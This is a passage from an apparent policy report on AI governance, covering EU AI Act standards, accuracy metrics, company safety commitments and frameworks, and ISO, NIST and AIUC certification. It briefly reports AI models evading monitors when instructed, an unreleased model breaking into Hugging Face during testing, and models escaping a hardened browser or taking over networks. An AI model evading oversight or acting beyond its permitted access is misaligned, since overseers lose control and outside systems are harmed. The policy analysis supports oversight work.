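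The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) give late standards as one reason the compliance burden was heavier than expected. They also cite member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities and conformity assessment systems, so finished standards alone would not have made the system ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

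The Act did not make its duties legally dependent on finished standards. Providers could have shown compliance by their own means, and the EU could have let the rules take effect while the drafts improved, as FERC did with its electricity standards. But FERC already had standards it considered good enough to approve, whereas in July 2026 the EU had none in the Official Journal for the AI Act. Legislators postponed the binding rules because the voluntary standards were late, to spare companies the cost of guessing how to comply.

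The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a feature that only makes a product more convenient doesn't count. It lets the Commission exempt a product from particular AI Act requirements if another product law already gives equivalent protection.

### What a standard can say about accuracy

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) follows this phrase from the Act to the standards. In its request for standards, the Commission explains that accuracy here means the system's ability to do its intended task, rather than the statistic of the same name, and that providers must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft standard prEN 18229-2 is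 meant to explain how to choose, measure and validate suitable metrics, and what to document.

The main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose 20 people in a group of 10,000 have it. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but finds none of the 20. Another program finds 18 of them but also sends 200 healthy people to a dermatologist. Its statistical accuracy is lower, at about 98%, but it is far more useful.

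Two other measures separate the programs better. Recall is the share of real cases that a program finds, which is 0% for the first program and 90% for the second. Precision is the share of a program's alarms that are correct, which is 18 out of 218, or about 8%, for the second program. Whether that precision is acceptable depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary appointment.

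A provider can also combine the two into a single F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. The second program scores about 0.15 with β = 1 and about 0.30 with β = 2, and no statistical fact determines which β is right.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what score is good enough. The choice of test data can also hide failures. A test set may contain the right share of women and of Black patients but too few Black women to show whether the software works for them.

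They expect the standard to leave these choices to providers but require them to choose carefully and record their reasons. This seems likely, since one threshold could hardly suit both skin cancer detection and exam marking. But it fits poorly with the Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards, which calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. An inspector can measure whether a machine guard is far enough from the blade, but a melanoma detector could satisfy every procedural clause of a standard and still miss more cancers than a doctor would accept. The provider would still have to meet Article 15 itself, and national authorities could challenge its judgement, but only case by case.

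### Objections to European standard-setting

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't see who drafts rules with legal effect.

The Commission replied that industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This counters the claim that companies fill the committee, but it is weak evidence against the claim that they dominate it, because a head count doesn't measure who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's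 online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer or clients.

Some of the other evidence supports the Commission. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for such organisations to take part. The trade unions' share averages €366,000 a year for standards work across all fields, which is modest for following a technical programme of this size.

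Fundamental rights raise a different problem because standards committees work by consensus among specialists and tend to avoid questions on which people's values differ, as the accuracy example shows. The Commission replies that its request calls for expertise in fundamental rights and that several rights organisations take part. Wider participation may help a committee notice questions of value, but it doesn't give the committee a mandate to settle them.

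Standards bodies also sell their standards, so companies and citizens have often had to pay to read texts with legal effect. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for access to harmonised standards. According to Euronews (2024), the judges found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards already cited in the Official Journal. Drafts and minutes are still not public, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and participant lists.

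Democratic control is weak during drafting and somewhat stronger afterwards. No elected body votes on a standard. The Commission reviews the final text. Once it has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The complainant wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission refused because those rules would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

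The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of standards was meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The finding mainly concerns whether the Commission supervises the process properly, and leaves open whether private committees should make these decisions at all.

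### Would the example proposal fit?

European product law already includes something close to the example proposal's power to delay a release. Where a notified body must approve a product, the manufacturer can't lawfully sell it until the body issues a certificate. Few instruments give an outside checker that much power before release, but most providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act will never need a certificate.

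The proposal's cyberattack test fits badly into a product assessment, which starts from an intended purpose defined by the provider and checks whether the product serves it safely. A frontier model has no single purpose, and the danger in the example comes from an ability that its developer may never advertise. Article 15 would not catch that ability, because its cybersecurity requirement covers attacks on the AI system, while the evaluators are testing whether the system can attack others. A model sold for sorting CVs could pass every accuracy and security test for that job and still be able to break into a company network.

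A cyber test can also become too easy before a standard that specifies it takes legal effect. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from public enquiry to legal effect. A workable standard would have to specify the testing procedure rather than a particular test network: how much access evaluators get, which version of the model they test, how hard they must try to bring out its abilities, and who receives the results. EN 18286 shows that a European standard can regulate how a company works as well as what it sells.

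Article 40 of the AI Act also allows harmonised standards for the separate duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission's current request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems. The EU has so far relied on a code of practice for general-purpose models.

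## Company safety commitments and how well they were kept, 2023 to 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models built on developers' earlier public promises. Seven companies agreed to the first major set with the White House in July 2023, and sixteen signed a more demanding set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers later compared the White House promises with what the companies had disclosed and found evidence for about half of what the average signatory had promised.

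### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024. The most important commitment was to test new models before major releases by red-teaming, which means attacking a system or trying to draw harmful behaviour out of it. Internal and external testers would look at weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself.

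Companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They agreed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. The other commitments covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer.

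The White House text set no danger thresholds. Companies promised to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon, but none of the eight commitments required them to withhold a model that could. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have argued that most of it did not apply. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

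The Seoul commitments filled part of this gap. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain what it would do if they were reached. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each also had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

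The signatories kept control of nearly everything else. They chose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" too. They had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders took part. The Seoul text includes both the outside test and the power to delay from the example proposal, but the developer decides whether to use either.

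Four developers had made a promise closer to the proposal at an earlier summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access.

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a company has published. By late 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight that had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies without a framework, including France's Mistral AI. It also lists IBM, which had only summarised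 its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices.

### How a safety framework works

In 2026, OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to a model that reached the framework's highest threshold. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose these areas because they could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

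Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can attack much harder targets with much more independence. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Critical level in November.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of that model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attack code for known software flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public that summer. Astra did well again, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser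 and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The Critical threshold has no pass mark, so OpenAI weighed several kinds of evidence and judged that Astra had reached it.

Models rated High need safeguards before release, and models rated Critical also need them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, it must "halt further development". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company later wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release". The two announcements don't establish whether this was the halt that the framework requires, because neither gives the date when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards.

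OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises senior management on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Senior management accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. For Astra, the evidence included a test in which the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to.

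The test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so another company could have followed the same framework and refused to release the model on the same evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards rarely specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

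A framework also depends on the developer noticing that a model has become dangerous. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to rewrite its safety framework, most of which it had written in 2023.

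### What the scoring studies found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teaming. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

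The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, and eleven scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because they also report that no company satisfied all three indicators. The other five companies could therefore have earned at most two points each, which would make the average across all sixteen just under 21%. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public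 information with the government, or that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list.

The scores measure disclosure, which can differ from compliance. Companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a firm with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it publicly. Some of the eleven zeros could therefore be unfair. Other scores are probably too generous. Labelling of AI-generated media averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies had commercial reasons to do that anyway. The study can't show how much the promises changed what companies did.

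In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. They concluded that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. This is a more serious problem than a low compliance score, because nobody can measure compliance with an unclear promise.

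### How companies revised their promises

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025).

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

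Anthropic still promises to delay models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, but only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also wait if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies if several companies have similar capabilities and one of Anthropic's competitors lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide whether to proceed, but they need further approval if their argument relies largely on the risks that rivals' models already create.

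Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The company also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards on its own. The research organisation RAND had judged the security level needed to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

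The ambiguity was real, but it alone does not justify dropping the promise, because Anthropic had previously applied the safeguards when results were uncertain. The argument from competition is stronger, but every developer can make it about the others, which would leave none of them bound.

These changes are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Signatories may let their approaches "evolve" if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length. But the promise not to deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for competition. No one is responsible for deciding whether a company that weakens its policy and explains why has still met its commitments.

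Other revisions were smaller and went in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests by the time it developed models at the current level | Looser | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser | Persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria |
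| April 2025 | OpenAI | Gave more weight to the risk that models used inside the company act against its intentions | Tighter | Such a model could defeat the controls on other risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security must stop | Looser | Few employees could steal a model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given |
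| July 2026 | Anthropic | Required fully unredacted risk reports to reach only 200 employees, instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error | Tighter | It had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face |

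Anthropic narrowed its security standard's coverage of insiders in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. The company argued that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on insider theft. That may be correct, but outsiders had no say in the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reasoning on persuasion. Mowshowitz accepted that society must do part of the work of resisting manipulation, but argued that this did not excuse the developer.

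Anthropic has mostly tightened its promises about disclosure and review but loosened those about what it must do before going ahead. Its 2026 policy introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, but the company calls those goals "not hard commitments".

### Can a broken promise break the law?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices if it shows that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and likely to affect their choices. The FTC has often applied this rule to privacy policies, which, like safety commitments, are promises that companies write for themselves. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information that users had been told they could keep private. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019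 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

A developer that falsely claimed to have run a safety test could face a similar case. The FTC might struggle to show that the claim was material, since few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's policy on biological weapons, though business customers are more likely to care.

Securities law separately protects investors by prohibiting materially false statements in connection with the sale of shares, including those of private companies. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first crash. That case concerned statements about a known problem, whereas American courts often dismiss claims based on vague or optimistic language because a reasonable investor would not rely on it.

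A framework on a company's website is not normally a contract with the public, but a customer can bind the developer more directly by insisting on a contract clause that requires it to follow the framework. The Pentagon used such clauses to make its contractors follow its cybersecurity standard.

These theories remain largely untested for frontier safety frameworks, and they would work best against specific statements of fact. OpenAI's statement that it monitors all external use of Astra with tools is either true or false, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving that a company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticise therefore also protects companies in court, and a lawyer might reasonably advise a developer to make fewer or vaguer promises.

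Developers have also begun to separate their voluntary policies from the documents that explain how they comply with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. The separation clarifies which promises a regulator can enforce, but it may also make the others easier for a company to weaken.

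### Delaying the law or drafting it

Some evidence fits the view that voluntary commitments give governments a reason not to legislate, but it doesn't prove it. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". In the United States, the 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but in February 2026 Anthropic complained that safety discussions had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. Governments also worried about economic growth and competition, and they might have done just as little without the commitments.

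Others saw the companies' voluntary pledges as a starting point for regulation. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said governments might use the pledges as a framework for later action. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

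OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and such frameworks later helped inform the rules in California, New York and the EU. Companies have also converged on some of the content. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most published thresholds for biology are slight variations on one question, whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon.

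The second view seems closer to the truth where legislators want companies to publish their policies and explain their decisions. Voluntary practice also showed that a model can spend months near a threshold without anyone being able to prove that it has crossed it. Legislators might otherwise have discovered this problem only after passing a law.

Company practice is much less helpful to a legislature that wants a power to stop a release. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and did so before the competitive situation it feared had arisen. OpenAI's delay to Astra lasted weeks and covered only part of the work. In both cases the developer decided how cautious it could be, and a law that only required it to follow its own framework would leave that decision to the developer.

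## ISO, NIST and private standards for AI, 2023 to 2026

Several organisations have written documents on managing AI risk that a law or contract could use in place of a developer's own safety framework. The best known come from NIST, the US standards agency, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A private firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has written a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

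### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibilities (govern), works out what a system is for and whom it could harm (map), tests it (measure), and acts on the results (manage). NIST lists outcomes to aim for under each function. These include regular assessments involving independent assessors, or at least staff who did not build the system, and an explicit decision about whether development or deployment should go ahead.

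The framework therefore contains loose versions of both halves of the example proposal. It advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that poses catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate and runs no certification scheme. An outsider would struggle to disprove a developer's claim to use the framework.

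In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove from the text references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST was still revising it in late October 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. None of those deletions concerns cyberattacks. Still, an administration can order changes to a NIST document, whereas changing an ISO standard takes the agreement of many countries.

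### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies and procedures through which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a software vendor's guide, counts 38 controls in the standard's annex. The organisation decides which of them apply and records its reasons in a "Statement of Applicability". It also decides which parts of the organisation to certify, which can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

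A certification body audits the organisation, and a national accreditation body checks the certification body. The British accreditation service, UKAS, approved BSI before any other certification body, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The American accreditor, ANAB, approved its first certification body in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

Ten months later, ISO/IEC 42006 added AI-specific rules for these certifiers, supplementing ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The new rules cover what auditors must know about AI, how certifiers should handle conflicts of interest, how long an audit must last, and how a certifier suspends or withdraws a certificate (ISO, 2025). They should make certificates more consistent, but the certificates still cover an organization's management system.

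Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. Such certificates normally run for three years, with a yearly surveillance audit. Fifteen months into that period, the AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended simulated network. The certificate could not have reflected that finding, because Schellman issued it before the model existed. A surveillance audit in the meantime would have checked whether Anthropic still followed its procedures.

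Even an audit on the day of release could miss the danger. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it can carry out a cyberattack unaided, and records the result. The standard requires designated managers to approve the risks that remain after the company applies its safeguards. If they do, and the paperwork is in order, the auditor could find full conformity, because the standard sets no threshold for judging a model too dangerous.

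An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value, because a company that never tested its models or put nobody in charge of releases should fail the audit. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, lists a European edition of the standard, but as CyberSaint points out, certification does not give European developers a legal presumption of conformity.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 covers one AI agent as a company has set it up, including its instructions, tools and permissions. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the customer's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent by attacking it, for instance by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC itself issues the certificate, according to the *Response to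 Consultation* it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026.

This standard is much closer to a test of behaviour than ISO/IEC 42001 is. Outside experts must test at least every three months for harmful outputs, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. The rules on cyberattacks are weaker, because requirement F001 requires the company to "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for cyberattacks but doesn't require an outsider to test them. Testing before deployment, under C002, is internal. C012 extends the quarterly outside tests to any other high-risk outputs in the company's own list of risks, so a company could add cyberattacks to that list.

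A buyer also learns little about the underlying model from a certificate for one agent. A bank's customer-service agent might pass easily because the bank gave it no tools for attacking anything, while the same model could break into a network for a user who gave it a command line. AIUC argues, conversely, that testing the model alone can't show whether a particular deployment has proper controls. Both points seem right, which is a reason to require both kinds of test.

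AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, advises customers on their gaps, runs the tests and awards the certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. Desai was writing about assessments of frontier developers and called AIUC's work promising, but the principle applies to AIUC too. The separate auditor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because AIUC decides who may audit. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence.

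In October 2026 AIUC partnered with a more established organisation, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA sets the criteria for SOC 2 examinations, in which an accounting firm reports on how a service company protects its customers' systems and data. They now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, and call this the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

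"Business risk" is an accurate label, because customers mainly want to know whether a vendor's agent will leak their data or issue a wrong refund. The pairing combines accountants, who can lose their licences, with technical tests they could not run alone. SOC 2 is also about to change. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on new criteria.

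### How a proposal becomes an ISO standard

The members of ISO are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain, and each has one vote. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee called SC 42 handles AI. Under ISO's general rules, a proposal goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Committee members vote, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of votes in favour, and four or five countries willing to supply experts |
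| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft; a committee can skip this stage | Consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the committee's votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text over 8 weeks, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes | The same majorities |

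An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, a shorter gap than the 84-day enquiry vote alone. At that rate, a developer could release more than a dozen models while one standard is being written.

The comparison is a little unfair to ISO, because a standard for testing procedures, unlike one that names a particular test, need not change with each model. A standard that American, Chinese and European bodies have all approved is also easier for any one government to adopt.

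### Faster routes

ISO also has quicker kinds of document. A technical specification needs the approval of two-thirds of the committee's voting members and skips the worldwide enquiry. A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority. Both still have to be drafted, which usually takes the longest. The joint ISO and IEC committee above SC 42 also accepts finished texts from approved outside organisations. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project's format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard this way in 2021. A good private standard for testing frontier models could take the same route.

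NIST can move faster because its guidance doesn't need a vote by countries. It issues a draft, takes comments and decides on the final text itself. Three of its drafts are relevant to the example proposal.

The first covers the misuse of foundation models, which companies can adapt to many purposes. NIST's initial 2024 draft included offensive cyberattacks among the risks. The second version, released in January 2025, took its definition of a dangerous model from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked that same month.

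NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced another draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with 60 days for comments. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, which would make it easier to compare tests that different evaluators ran under different conditions. It does not cover expert-led testing, such as the sessions in which GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser. NIST's testing centre, which wrote the draft, expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

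The newest draft, AI 200-2, was open for comments from August to October 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. The method is sensible for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, but it could be counterproductive in a rule on frontier models, because two developers could both follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

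Industry groups can be even faster. The Frontier Model Forum needs only its members' agreement to publish a report, and its comparison of biological danger thresholds shows that such reports can usefully describe common practice. But the companies that write these reports would also have to follow the resulting rule, so a legislature would have reason to check a report before adopting it.

### How laws and contracts use these documents

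Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The law does not name a standard, so it can accommodate new ones without an amendment. However, developers choose the standards themselves and could probably comply by describing a fairly weak use of them. The published frameworks still let readers see which standards a developer leaves out, and once several developers cite the same one, it becomes awkward for the others to explain why they don't.

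A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a legal defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the legislature postponed before it took effect, offered a similar defence and also named ISO/IEC 42001. These laws give companies a strong reason to adopt a voluntary framework. The Texas law mainly prohibits building AI for harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm, and Colorado's dealt with discrimination, so neither targets dangerous capabilities.

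The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile, so its conditions change when NIST revises the profile, without a vote in Texas. This avoids the problem of outdated standards, which the Pentagon has with its 2020 list of security requirements, but it also gives whoever directs NIST some influence over Texas law.

A voluntary document can matter in court even without such a clause. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that a NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs who want to show that a company was careless.

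FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, is the clearest example in purchasing. A commercial cloud service, including one that runs an AI model, generally needs FedRAMP authorisation before federal agencies put government data on it. The programme bases its requirements on a NIST catalogue of security controls, which, like the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, cover only attacks on the system itself. NIST reports that its testing centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. That could lead to a purchasing condition, but the agreement doesn't oblige vendors to pass an evaluation.

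Insurance is the newest route. AIUC links its certificate to insurance cover through Lloyd's of London. AgentCertified, an unattributed website and so weak evidence, lists an independent audit and more than 5,000 simulated attacks as conditions for cover. The argument for this arrangement is that a tester with money at stake has a reason to test properly, according to the notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani. This is persuasive for ordinary losses but much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit however much damage the model does.

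### Where the example proposal could go first

AIUC could probably adopt the testing half soonest. Sensiba reports that AIUC updates its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter, and requirement C012 already provides for outside tests of additional risks. AIUC would have to make cyberattack tests compulsory and move them ahead of deployment. The bigger obstacle is that AIUC-1 applies to agents in use, and frontier developers don't have to submit unreleased models to AIUC.

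NIST would be a better place for the test method, even if it took some months longer. Its drafts already cover cyber misuse and the reporting of results, and its testing centre has experience with frontier models. The drafts still lack a procedure for expert-led cyber tests. Someone would also have to set a threshold, which NIST has so far left to each organisation.

ISO, NIST and private standards bodies cannot delay a model's release. A standard could require a developer to wait for the evaluators' approval, but if the developer releases the model without it, a certifier can only withdraw the developer's certificate. A government buyer could refuse to purchase the model, and an insurer could refuse to cover it. That might persuade a company that depends on them to wait, but stronger measures would require a statute.

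## How the EU turned safety commitments into duties for general-purpose models, 2023 to 2025

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a code of practice gives the detail. The code's safety chapter is forty pages long, and much of its structure is based on developers' own safety frameworks.

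### A late addition to the Act

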